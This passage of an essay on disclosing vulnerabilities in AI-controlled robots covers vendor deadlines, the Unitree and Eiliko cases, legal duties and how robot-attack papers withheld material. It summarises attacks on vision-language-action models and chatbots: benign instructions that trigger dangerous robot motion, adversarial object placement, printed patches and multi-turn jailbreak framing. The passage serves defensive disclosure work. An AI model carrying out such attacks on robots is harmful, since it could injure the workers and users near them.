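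| The integrator, which installed the arm and connected it to the press | Change the connection, and warn its other customers | Days or weeks |
| The robot maker | Warn every buyer, and add checks on the arm's actions | Weeks or months |
| The model provider | Retrain the model or add a filter | Months, with no guarantee of a full fix |

Failure-First's SRDA procedure starts at the bottom of this table. When a finding concerns a specific model, the researcher notifies the model's provider and, for tier 1 findings, the relevant safety institutes. The procedure does not mention integrators or factories, although one band of the project's urgency score calls for notifying deployers. For a structural weakness, researchers should probably reverse the order, because the factory can act first.

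The researcher rarely knows which factories use a robot, but the maker or integrator does. The report should therefore ask the maker or integrator to warn customers by a stated date, and should describe an interim measure that customers can take. If the researcher knows of a factory where the robot arm works at a press, they have little reason to wait for the maker before calling the factory.

Whom to notify also depends on where the fix would go. Modern Robotics describes a researcher who found that a certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. SharkNinja fixed this in its cloud service in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install. A fix in a robot's firmware (the software built into the machine) reaches only the robots that receive the update.

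### The private report

A useful report states the product and firmware version, the setting in which the attack is dangerous, the evidence and the proposed publication date. The firmware version can affect whether an attack works. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and a colleague reported a flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog in October 2025. Unitree asked them to check it on newer firmware. Their original attack no longer worked there, but the same day they found another way to exploit the underlying code.

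Brevity helps because vendors now receive many reports written with AI. Google has cut its standard rewards for flaws in Chrome because AI tools make it easy to produce detailed reports of little value, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Google asks for concise reports with a demonstration its staff can repeat, and gives extra consideration to those that suggest a fix. Another program, the Internet Bug Bounty, temporarily stopped accepting reports.

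A private report can also leak. Laflamme gave Unitree the Go2 report through a tracked web address that search engines could not index. About a week later, a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory shared the report on X, apparently without knowing it was confidential. Somebody had passed on the link without permission. The researcher deleted the post when asked. Sending each recipient only what it needs would limit the damage from a leak. The factory needs to know that the press can start early and how to prevent an injury, but not the model provider's test cases.

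### Deadlines

A deadline gives the vendor time to act and prevents it from postponing publication forever. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says it sets deadlines because they encourage vendors to repair flaws faster, and because attackers independently find the same flaws often enough to make waiting risky.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* set different disclosure periods. VulnCheck is a security company that also coordinates disclosures.

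| Organisation | Normal deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | Shorter for especially serious or exploited flaws, longer when standards or core components must change |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after a fix that arrives within the 90 | 7 days for a flaw that attackers are using, and up to 14 days' grace for a fix that is nearly ready |
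| VulnCheck | 120 days to fix the flaw or publish an advisory | VulnCheck may tell its customers earlier so they can protect themselves |

Under Project Zero's rule, if a vendor releases a fix on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, on day 77. If the vendor has no fix by day 90, Project Zero normally publishes the details then.

CERT/CC's pages differ on when the 45 days begin. The disclosure policy counts from the initial report, while *An Overview of the Coordination Process* counts from the first attempt to contact the vendor. Under either rule, a vendor cannot delay the deadline by ignoring email. The gap will usually be small, but a researcher should ask for the deadline as a calendar date.

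Failure-First describes established practice less accurately. It calls 90 days the typical window and mentions CERT/CC in the same comparison, but doesn't note that CERT/CC's default is 45 days. It also describes the software norm as fixing a flaw before disclosing it, and argues that this fails when no patch exists. But CERT/CC and Project Zero both publish once the deadline passes, even without a patch, so their policies suit structural weaknesses better than Failure-First suggests.

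The project also says that software disclosure includes no consultation with affected users. CERT/CC does sometimes share information early with vendors, outside experts and critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk. But neither CERT/CC's policy nor the other two mention the people who work beside a machine.

### Whether AI has made 90 days too long

In 2026 many security specialists argued that AI had made long embargoes pointless. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports an expert's warning that AI can turn a patch into a working attack within 30 minutes. AI also speeds up the discovery of flaws. The security company Mandiant used an AI system to find more than 100 critical flaws in two days during one investigation, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

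Some software maintainers have already changed how they release fixes. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026) quotes a message from the developer Willy Tarreau, who says he predicted "the death of embargoes" months earlier. Tarreau now releases fixes without delay and leaves unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes.

Google Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline for vendors. On 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had resolved. The median time was 42 days, and only three took longer than 90. Another six had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Pixel and Android products. So 90 days is still achievable for large software companies, and often more than they need.

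Project Zero's main change has been to notify the public earlier. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. The trial also covers Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws. The team aims to shorten the time between a supplier fixing a flaw and the fix reaching products built on the supplier's code.

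Robot makers also build on other companies' code and models, so such a notice could help them. A factory that saw its robot arm on the list could ask the maker what to do. But the notice would also give attackers a hint. Naming "image codecs" at Apple leaves a great deal of code to search, while naming one robot's Bluetooth service would tell an attacker with an AI agent almost exactly where to look. A robotics researcher could therefore name the robot and leave out the component.

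The argument for very short embargoes is strongest when a vendor can send a fix to every device at once. Many robots need testing before an update, and some need new hardware, such as a sensor, which would not arrive sooner under a one-week deadline. The better response to faster attackers is to warn operators earlier, tell them what they can do themselves, and keep a firm date for the public report.

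### Coordinators and identifiers

If a vendor does not reply, or several companies share the problem, the researcher can ask CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC may decline even a valid report because the severity is low or its staff are busy. The researcher should therefore keep trying to reach the vendor and not assume that submitting a form means someone is handling the case.

National agencies can also coordinate disclosure. Spain's INCIBE published records of three flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) describes how someone on the local network could disconnect the robot's operator and prevent them from regaining control. Modern Robotics reports that INCIBE knew of no solution. Operators can at least learn from the public record that they need to secure the network themselves.

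A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-12991, is a public number for one flaw. Factories, vendors and database maintainers use it to confirm they are discussing the same problem. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers. CERT/CC prefers that vendors who are authorities number the flaws in their own products, but it will assign a number itself if no affected vendor is an authority or if the vendor declines.

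Obtaining a vulnerability identifier can take hours or weeks. Laflamme first tried to reserve identifiers for the Go2 flaws on 5 January 2026. On 20 February he contacted VulnCheck, which reserved two that day.

VicOne, a security firm, is a more specialised option for robot researchers. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers robot software and hardware, as well as AI systems that directly control physical behaviour, including how they perceive and make decisions. As written, this could include a weakness in a VLA. But a CVE normally refers to particular products, so the system would be a poor fit for a benign-instruction attack that works on most language-driven robots. A researcher could still request CVE numbers for the robots on which they confirmed the attack.

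VicOne also helped build the robot-flaw database described earlier, which the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026. VicOne and the community are closely connected, since CTFtime lists VicOne's researchers as the organisers of the community's hacking event. VicOne sells security and so has an interest in showing that robots are insecure. Others should therefore check the database's totals, though this is no reason to distrust individual records.

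The group assessed 1,134 records, which include drones and AI software as well as robots. In 897 of them (79%), attackers could exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby. In 167 of the 255 robot records, they could do so over a network without a login or any action by the user. If those figures are roughly right, warning owners to put their robots on a separate network would help in many cases, even before a fix exists.

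For AI software, 90% of the records had a confirmed fix, far more than the half reported earlier for robots. The true share of repaired robot flaws may be higher, because a maker can fix a flaw without telling anyone. Before reporting a flaw, a researcher can check the database to see whether it is already public. An older collection, which the security company Alias Robotics announced in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, also adopted a 90-day deadline for new flaws.

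### Three reports to Unitree

Researchers have reported serious flaws to Unitree at least three times since 2025, and the company's behaviour changed markedly in between.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre gave the name UniPwn to the 2025 takeover flaw discussed earlier. They tried to reach Unitree through LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses from 14 May 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, but the same article also dates the first attempts to April. They published their findings on 20 September.

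PC Gamer's *Horrible news exploit found in humanoid robots* quotes the researchers' complaint that Unitree showed "no meaningful engagement" and gave them no timetable for a fix. This is hard to reconcile with AHA!'s record that Unitree mentioned a fix in July and said it might take years. A published log of who wrote to whom, and when, would resolve such discrepancies.

Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) argues that when a manufacturer fails to act, a public release can warn people and point them to workarounds. That is a good case for publishing a warning in September, but a weaker one for releasing a working attack, since owners had no update to install. The CVE record for the main flaw is dated 26 September, so owners had no CVE number to search for during the first six days after publication.

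The Go2 report began much better. Laflamme wrote to Unitree on 29 October 2025 and got a reply the next day. By 18 November the company had reproduced both flaws, and on 19 November it opened a formal disclosure program. Laflamme thinks Unitree was trying to rebuild trust after UniPwn. The publicity may well have caused the change, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had other reasons to protect its reputation.

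On 24 February 2026, three days before the planned publication, Unitree released a patch for the flaw that required tampering with the phone app's data. The other flaw will probably remain in the EDU version for researchers and developers, because Unitree says it follows from that version's purpose. Laflamme's account of the patches relies on what Unitree told him. Owners of an EDU robot should assume that anyone on its network may be able to control it.

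Applying the current policies to these two cases shows how patient the researchers were:

| Case | First contact | CERT/CC, 45 days | Project Zero, 90 days | VulnCheck, 120 days | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | 14 May 2025 | 28 June | 12 August | 11 September | 20 September 2025 |
| Go2 | 29 October 2025 | 13 December | 27 January | 26 February | 27 February 2026 |

Both waited longer than any of the three policies requires. In the Go2 case, Unitree's patch came too late even for Project Zero's grace period. The extra month let most owners receive a fix before the details came out. Waiting helped much less with UniPwn, because Unitree had no fix ready.

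The third report, which Laflamme called UniBLEed, covered the G1 EDU flaw scored earlier. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Laflamme discovered the problem in Unitree's cloud service in May 2026, and Unitree fixed it within about two months of his report. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. Paganini reports a reward of $5,000, but Modern Robotics reports $6,700.

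He published on 27 August, after the cloud fix had blocked the exact attack he demonstrated. According to The Hacker News, an attacker now needed an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The flaws in the robot's firmware remained. New firmware followed on 1 September, and VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists version 1.5.2 and earlier as affected.

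With five more days, owners might therefore have received an update along with the news. None of these accounts shows whether Laflamme knew that the firmware was coming. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking the vendor shortly before publication for a release date and allowing a short extension if the date is credible, as Project Zero does.

### A company that does not answer

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a less cooperative vendor. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations between people and their Eiliko companion robots, along with more than 31,000 children's profiles, and could rewrite a robot's memory. A reporter for The Verge, which investigated the case, bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal produced the full transcript within minutes.

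Azdoufal later changed what the reporter's robot said, making it speak sexually explicit commands. He said an attacker could have done the same to all 68,000 robots at once. TechSpot reported on 17 October that Energize Lab would not answer questions.

This finding would probably rate low for severity under SRDA, because a small talking toy can't do much physical damage. It still needed urgent notification, because parents could switch the robot off the day they heard about it and data protection authorities could order the company to act. The rating scales in earlier sections measure injury, so researchers should treat risks to private data and the manipulation of children as separate grounds for notification.

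The Verge tested the claim by buying a robot and retrieving its reporter's own conversation, which is a good model for others because it didn't require reading a stranger's. Azdoufal also searched the database for the word "suicide" and retrieved what real users had said, which was not needed to prove the claim.

The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | Vendor's response | Fix status |
|---|---|---|
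| UniPwn | Little engagement, according to the finders | Unfixed on 7 October 2025 |
| Go2 | Replied within a day and reproduced both flaws | One patched, the other likely to stay in EDU robots |
| UniBLEed | Fixed the cloud service and paid a reward | Firmware released on 1 September 2026, not checked by Laflamme |
| Energize Lab | Did not answer journalists' questions | Unconfirmed |

All four concern conventional flaws in software or cloud services, so they don't show how a vendor would respond to a weakness in the AI model itself.

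### When no single vendor is responsible

A benign-instruction attack may affect robots from a dozen makers that use models from several providers. Reporting it to each company separately is slow, and a researcher will probably miss some. Each company can also reply that the problem is another company's responsibility.

AI researchers have proposed shared channels for this situation. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) suggests adapting the software disclosure process to AI and adding an independent panel to settle disputes. The panel could help in the press example, where the model provider might reasonably answer that its model correctly obeyed a harmless instruction. Someone other than the provider or the researcher would then have to decide whether this is a flaw.

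*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form, disclosure programs that protect researchers from legal action, and a way to send one report to every developer whose systems may share the flaw. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool described earlier, already does part of this by passing reports to CERT/CC's platform. A report about a robot would still need details that a form for chatbots may not request, such as the body the model controls and what that body can reach.

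An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that disclosure programs need to decide whether to accept universal jailbreaks, who assesses them and how long the embargo should be when every customer of a model is affected. For a robot weakness with no known fix, it makes sense to set a deadline for a warning rather than a repair, because companies can spend 45 days agreeing on interim measures and telling their customers.

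CERT/CC's policy allows more time before disclosure when a repair requires hard changes, such as a new standard. If a researcher applied that exception to a structural weakness, the embargo might never end. The extra time should cover only the operational detail, if anything.

Failure-First also recommends that researchers notify AI safety institutes, which governments set up to evaluate advanced models. The UK's institute has tested the hacking ability of leading models, so it has access to some of the companies that would need to respond. The institutes are less familiar with robots. Failure-First writes that Australia's institute, founded in January 2026, seems to focus on language models, and that the department funding it also promotes industry. An institute can be a useful extra recipient, but researchers can't count on it to contact factories.

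### Telling the people who work beside robots

Failure-First argues that researchers have a duty to warn workers who share a site with a vulnerable machine, and that current practice in AI safety leaves these workers out. It proposes notifying worker safety representatives and writing the material so that people in occupational health and safety can understand it.

The proposal to warn workers is sensible because they bear the risk and can reduce it. A press operator who knows that the arm may start the press at the wrong moment can lock the machine before reaching inside and ask the employer for a sensor. A safety representative may know about an older near miss that security researchers haven't heard of. Nobody seems to have measured whether such warnings reduce injuries from robots, so the case for them rests on common sense and on how easy they are to try.

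Failure-First's practical plan falls short of its argument because it would cover worker safety in briefings to a Standards Australia committee and the Australian safety institute, which reach workers only if somebody passes them on. If the researcher knows which workplace is affected, they could send the employer a one-page notice and ask for it to go to the safety representative as well. Otherwise, unions and workplace safety regulators can probably reach more sites than a researcher working alone.

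A warning to a whole workforce could also reach someone who would misuse it. In the earlier press example, an employee could repeat a published attack more easily than an outsider. The notice should therefore describe the danger and the protective measure, but leave out the wording and timing of the instruction used in the attack. "The arm may start the press while your hands are inside, so lock it first" is enough for workers to protect themselves.

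When to tell workers depends on whether a patch is coming. If the weakness is structural and no patch is coming, waiting gains nothing, so workers should hear when the factory does. If a patch is coming, as with a hard-coded Bluetooth key, an early notice might prompt a curious employee to look for the flaw. Workers could instead be told to keep the robot switched off near the public until the update arrives, and given the reason later.

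### Pressure from vendors

A company that receives a report has an interest in keeping it quiet. Failure-First's Report 89, the document that introduced SRDA, proposes four safeguards:

- The outside reviewer must not work for the model provider or have financial ties to it.
- The review is only advisory.
- If the vendor has not responded after 90 days, the researcher treats this as acceptance of publication.
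- The researcher documents the review and may publish that record.

These are mostly good rules. The condition about financial ties should extend to the robot maker and the integrator, who may have more to lose than the model provider. Most of Failure-First's named team members are sessions of Anthropic's Claude, so by the spirit of its own rule, they should not review a finding about an Anthropic model.

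Researchers do not need to treat a vendor's silence as acceptance. CERT/CC tells vendors when it plans to publish and does not need their agreement. Claiming an agreement that the vendor never gave could cause a dispute. Treating silence as acceptance also does not cover a vendor that answers every message but keeps asking for more time. The hard deadline should apply in that case too.

As evidence of the danger, Report 89 mentions Hewlett-Packard's response to the researcher Mike Lynn in 2005, but it cites no source and names the wrong company. Lynn's dispute was with Cisco and his employer, Internet Security Systems. He had planned to describe a flaw in Cisco's routers at the Black Hat security conference. When the two companies tried to stop the talk, he resigned and gave it anyway. They took him to court, and he agreed in a settlement not to discuss the material further. Hewlett-Packard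 had threatened a different group of researchers, SnoSoft, in 2002, which may explain the error.

The correction matters because some of the pressure on Lynn came from his employer, and none of the four safeguards covers pressure from an employer. A researcher at a robotics company or security firm should get the employer's written agreement to the publication date before contacting the vendor.

Vendors can also restrict researchers by contract. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal consequences of a non-disclosure agreement before they report a flaw. The non-disclosure agreement in Failure-First's D-Score table binds the recipient, but one that binds the researcher could prevent them from warning a factory. Researchers can sometimes accept a reward and still publish, as Laflamme did three weeks after accepting Unitree's money.

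Researchers who fear retaliation can report through CERT/CC, which gives the vendor their name unless they ask it not to. Threatening a researcher is also less useful when a second organisation already has the report.

### Laws that override a rating

A disclosure tier is voluntary, and the law may require something different. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most connected robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

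A robot maker that rated such a flaw 10 or more on the D-Score could not follow the recommendation to keep it in an internal file. The duty to report falls on manufacturers, not on outside researchers who find a flaw. This part of the Act does not require a manufacturer to report an attack that nobody has used outside the laboratory.

From 11 December 2027, broader duties will require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom advise suppliers to explain publicly how researchers can report a flaw and to define how staff will assess and repair it. Small robot makers can hand some of this work to a national response team. If Unitree had published a way to report flaws by May 2025, the UniPwn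 researchers would not have needed to look for a contact on LinkedIn.

Chinese regulations in force since September 2021 require a company that learns of a flaw in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. A researcher who reports a flaw in confidence to a Chinese manufacturer such as Unitree should therefore expect the Chinese government to learn of it long before the public does. This is a reason to send the company what it needs to repair the flaw, but not a finished attack tool.

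Under the same regulations, people in China who find flaws generally may not publish them before the vendor has a fix, and they may not give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. For example, a researcher in Shanghai who found a weakness in an American robot could tell its manufacturer but could not send the undisclosed details to CERT/CC.

Legal protection for researchers is less consistent than these duties. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a robot maker can still sue. Under the policy, researchers are also expected to avoid harming people, which gives them another reason to test dangerous movements on foam blocks and to read no more private data than they need to prove the flaw.

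France has protected people who report flaws in good faith since 2016, but HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* notes that the protection applies only if they report to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and no one else. On a strict reading, someone who also told the robot's maker, the factory and its safety representative would lose that protection. A researcher in France who wants to warn all of them should speak to a lawyer first, or ask ANSSI to pass the warning on.

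## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

After notifying the people who can act, a researcher has to decide what everyone else may read. In *The Evaluator's Dilemma*, Failure-First sorts the material into three levels:

| Level | Content | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The kind of weakness, why it exists and overall statistics | Everyone |
| Method | How the researcher built, ran and graded the tests | Other evaluators, and companies using the robots, under agreed terms |
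| Operational detail | Prompts that often work on a named model | The model's provider and regulators |

The project is inconsistent about who can see the material in the last row. Its heading for that level names the companies that use the robots, but the text below it names model providers. A factory whose robot arm works at a hydraulic press could see the dangerous instruction according to the heading, but not according to the text. The factory can fit a safety sensor without the instruction, but should be able to request it to test whether the sensor works.

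Failure-First publishes its patterns and keeps the rest in a private repository, but it applies its disclosure levels inconsistently. It classifies its 319 scenarios for attacking VLAs as methods, a level open to other evaluators, even though they include complete prompts. It also classifies every report on its website as pattern-level, while stating that some of its reports give enough method for others to reproduce an attack. Labelling each file by what a reader could do with it would prevent most of these mistakes.

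### Where the split works and where it fails

Some material falls between the levels. Failure-First proposes always publishing the conditions that make a weakness dangerous, the attack's success rate with the sample size, and the kinds of evaluation that miss the weakness. It proposes case-by-case decisions on scenarios a reader could reconstruct, safety advice that reveals the attack, and comparisons that show which model is weakest.

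It is hard to decide whether to publish comparisons of how often different robots obey dangerous instructions. A factory choosing between two robot arms needs this information, but an attacker could also use it to choose a target. The comparison is less useful to an attacker who wants to hurt someone at a particular factory, because that attacker can't choose which arm the factory owns. That favours publishing the comparison, unless the maker of the weaker arm is about to release a fix.

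Describing a weakness while withholding the details needed to exploit it works well for plans that drift towards harm over many steps. A researcher can explain that a long plan may become dangerous without giving the sequence of requests that misleads a particular model. This approach works less well for a hard-coded key, because an attacker who learns that the key exists knows where to look, though withholding the key itself still slows them down.

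Failure-First concedes that the split between what to publish and what to withhold fails for benign-instruction attacks, because the attack is the use of ordinary language. If a researcher removes that from the paper, no finding is left. Yet the same report recommends publishing the pattern and withholding specific scenarios, which implies that there is still something to withhold.

As the press example showed, researchers can publish the general danger of these attacks in full and withhold the facts about a particular place, which nobody else needs.

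### Four ways to release an attack

A researcher can publish only the general pattern of an attack, publish the attack together with a test or defence, withhold the details for a fixed period, or share them only with vetted people. The drawbacks described below are reasoned estimates, since none of the sources measures them.

| Option | Cost to replication | Cost to defenders outside the circle |
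|---|---|---|
| Pattern only | Others cannot check the results | They must invent their own tests |
| Attack with a test or defence | Low | High if the defence does not fit their robots |
| Embargo of 12 to 24 months | The model may be gone by then | They wait, perhaps while attackers find the attack |
| Vetted access | Depends on who holds the material | Small firms and safety engineers may not qualify |

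**Publishing only the pattern** is Failure-First's current practice, and the project calls it the most conservative choice. Readers can use its published counts to recompute how often its grader judged benign-instruction attacks benign, but they can't check those verdicts because the responses are private. Similarly, a robot maker learns that its arm may be vulnerable but gets nothing to test it with.

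**Attack with a test or defence.** *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both an attack on VLAs and a defence, and its code and other materials are public. The attack leaves the instruction unchanged and adds an object, such as a knife, where the arm is likely to touch it. The team used the resulting unsafe runs, along with safe ones, to train a guard that monitors the model's internal signals and stops the robot when it detects signs of danger.

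In simulation, the guard cut the attack's success rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks it had trained on, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. The robot's success at ordinary tasks fell by about 4 and 10 percentage points. This is good evidence that attack data can help build a defence. However, the team built the guard for one model, π0, while the attack worked on six and needed no access to their internals. A company that rents a closed model could not install the guard, so it would face a published attack without that defence.

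Before choosing this option, a researcher should therefore estimate how many of the affected robots the defence would protect. Failure-First's version is less strict, because a proposed detection method is enough. Evaluators can work on an untested proposal, but it does not yet protect anyone.

Published tests also lose value as developers train their models to pass them. Failure-First recommends dating each test, keeping some scenarios unpublished, and replacing those regularly. It has no evidence that developers have trained models to pass its own tests, but the precaution has few drawbacks and also keeps some working attacks from being published.

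A published test should come with a list of what it misses. Suppose a robot passes 95% of a set of tests, but none of them involves an ordinary instruction in a dangerous place, such as beside an industrial press. A factory manager could easily take the 95% to mean that the robot is safe near the press. Failure-First proposes a short card on which evaluators tick the attack families they cannot detect. This would help if buyers saw the card next to the score.

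Failure-First suggests a longer embargo of 12 to 24 months because structural weaknesses take longer to address than ordinary flaws. Researchers would publish the pattern immediately and the scenarios later, "unless a defense has been deployed". Read literally, that condition means releasing the details if robots are still vulnerable and withholding them if they are protected. The project's SRDA report more sensibly calls for releasing details once defences exist or the embargo ends.

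Withholding details of an attack that has no defence can still add safety after a 24-month embargo. On the rediscovery rates discussed earlier, the chance that someone else finds the attack in that time is 11% to 36%, so it would probably still be unknown. Failure-First argues that further secrecy adds no safety by then and that the details can be released, but these rates don't support that. It makes more sense to treat the end of the embargo as a deadline for a new decision, with published reasons. Failure-First also warns that long embargoes could become normal because they suit vendors, and publishing the reasons would make that harder.

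Waiting also makes replication harder. The BadRobot paper notes that companies may add safeguards after hearing about the attacks, so other researchers may not be able to reproduce the results. After two years, a provider may have withdrawn the model. Saving the model's responses would at least let others check how the team graded them.

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chatbots' safeguards hold up over several turns of conversation, provides an example of vetted access. The paper names the general approaches that succeeded, such as presenting a request as academic work, but leaves out the exact prompts. Researchers can ask the author for the full materials. The author also withheld the descriptions of two test objectives but offers summaries to "verified AI safety researchers".

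Sharing the prompts only on request lets a qualified researcher repeat the work without giving the prompts to everyone. But one person decides who qualifies, and a factory safety engineer might not count as an AI safety researcher. The author could also change jobs and stop answering requests. For a robot attack, the team should publish its criteria, name a second person who holds the files, and promise a reply within, say, two weeks.

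The options can be combined. For the arm at the press, the researcher could publish the warning immediately and offer robot makers a version of the test that uses foam blocks. The makers could then check whether their arms start too early, without learning anything about a real factory.

### What published papers did

Some of the papers below describe attacks discussed earlier, and others came from a search for ethics statements. The search favours papers that have such a statement, and only four of the papers are robot studies from 2025 and 2026, so they illustrate different practices but can't show how common each one is.

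The 2024 RoboPAIR paper, which describes an attack on three robot systems, includes examples of working prompts. The researchers talked to NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree before releasing it. The paper argues that the robots could not yet cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that published attacks on chatbots had helped others build defences.

BadRobot also reports notifying robot makers and AI developers before publication. It promises to release the full replication materials through a managed access program, but its reproducibility statement says the code and resources are already public. The public files may leave out the most sensitive prompts, but readers cannot tell from the paper what was withheld.

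The paper's argument about risk is also confusing. It says that the robots tested lack the reasoning needed to cause harm unsupervised, and that commercial robots typically don't have this limitation. That should increase concern about commercial robots, but the paper concludes that they warrant little.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes printed patches that disrupt a robot when they appear in its camera's view. *PASA-KV* (2026) covers attacks on the visual processing of robot-control models and includes tests on a real robot arm. *ADVERSA* and *VisInject* (2026) cover other systems but are useful for comparison. *VisInject* studies images altered to control what vision-language models write.

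| Paper | Contact with vendors | Public material | Restricted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPAIR, 2024 | Before release | Example prompts | None stated |
| BadRobot, Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Before release | Code and resources | Full replication materials, according to one statement |
| ANNIE, Huang and colleagues, 2025 | None stated | Code | None stated |
| *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025 | None stated | Code | None stated |
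| RedVLA, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | None stated | Code and other materials | None stated |
| *PASA-KV*, 2026 | None stated | Code, model and results planned | Attack materials, until someone reviews the risk of misuse |
| *VisInject*, 2026, not robots | No frontier provider contacted | Images, code and data | No attack material |
| *ADVERSA*, 2026, not robots | None before publication | General approaches | Exact prompts and two objectives |

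"None stated" means only that the paper's main text and ethics statement do not mention contacting a company. The researchers may have done so without reporting it. ANNIE and RedVLA have no ethics statement between the conclusion and the references.

Both teams from 2024 reported contacting companies, but none of the four newer robot papers mentions doing so, possibly because the earlier teams attacked commercial products, while the newer ones mostly attacked models that researchers share. But those models have developers too. RedVLA's targets included π0, whose developer, the company Physical Intelligence, could have passed a warning on to robot builders who use it.

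*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* acknowledges in its ethics statement that its patches could endanger people and that someone could misuse the method. The code was already on GitHub. The paper says it aims to encourage defences, and it includes one, but it does not explain why publishing the code was better than sharing it with defenders first.

*PASA-KV* is more cautious and calls for a review before anyone releases attack materials, but it does not say who should carry out the review or what would count as too risky. Its authors do plan to release the trained model they attacked, along with code and results. Releasing the model helps replication because other teams can test their own attacks and defences on it.

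The two comparison papers give reasons for not notifying vendors. *VisInject* reports that its altered images made small open models write the attacker's chosen text only about 0.2% of the time, and that the attack did not work on deployed frontier systems. It concludes that the attack had little value to attackers and that no company needed a private report. Both conclusions seem reasonable for that attack. For a robot, though, a low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, 500 attempts at 0.2% would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

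*ADVERSA* notified nobody because the successful approaches were already well known. That is a weak reason, because the exact prompts worked on products from named companies, which could have used them as test cases. Sending them would have taken one email per company.

Disclosure practice varies just as much outside robotics. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys 50 papers on attacks and defences that use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Some authors released their code openly, some delayed it and some included a disclosure statement. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the field would benefit from a more uniform norm, though they do not say which practice is best. They also suggest contacting model providers before publishing an attack that transfers to deployed closed systems.

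### Conference rules

Conferences could establish that norm because authors want their papers accepted. Security conferences have gone furthest. In recent years the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has asked authors who find a vulnerability to describe how they are protecting users. It has considered 45 to 90 days' notice to vendors before publication reasonable, and longer periods only in exceptional cases. A 12-month embargo on a whole paper would be hard to reconcile with that timeline, but authors could publish it on time and delay only the operational detail.

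USENIX Security has required a discussion of ethics since its 2025 edition. It also expects authors to share their code and data by default, or to explain why they can't. This policy suits research on robot attacks fairly well, because authors can withhold a working prompt but have to give a reason that reviewers can question.

Machine learning conferences pay more attention to the general effects of research. The NeurIPS checklist covers, among other things, safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. ICLR, which published BadRobot, encourages an ethics statement and a reproducibility statement. BadRobot contains conflicting promises about access in those two statements, so reviewers should read them together.

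IEEE, which sponsors the large robotics conference ICRA, requires authors who experiment on people to report whether an ethics board approved the work. This rule protects volunteers beside the robot during a test, but not workers whom someone later attacks using the published method.

A robotics conference could close much of this gap by requiring authors to answer three questions on its submission form: whom they told about the attack, if anyone, and when; what they are withholding; and who can get the withheld material.

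### Review before publication

Failure-First asks researchers to review a finding before publishing anything about it, including a blog post. The researchers would first write down their four SRDA ratings for the finding and keep the document. The project suggests that a robotics safety researcher, an industrial safety engineer or an AI evaluation specialist do the advisory outside review of tier 1 findings.

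The industrial safety engineer would be the best choice for the press. An AI specialist may agree that no defence exists because there is no fix for the model, while an engineer would probably think of adding a sensor within minutes.

Failure-First also proposes a review before risky experiments begin, because ethics boards generally cover research on people and not tests on AI models. It asks five questions:

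- What could the test do to people, objects and the robot itself?
- How could someone misuse the results?
- Which specific defence would the results help to improve?
- Could a simulation, fewer trials or a safer setup answer the question?
- How will the team disclose what it finds?

The Blindfold team did part of this by replacing dangerous objects with harmless ones. Failure-First notes that the researchers made this decision themselves, without formal review. The question about defences is the most useful for deciding what to publish later. If a test would only show that a known attack also works on one more robot, the team may not need to create another working example.

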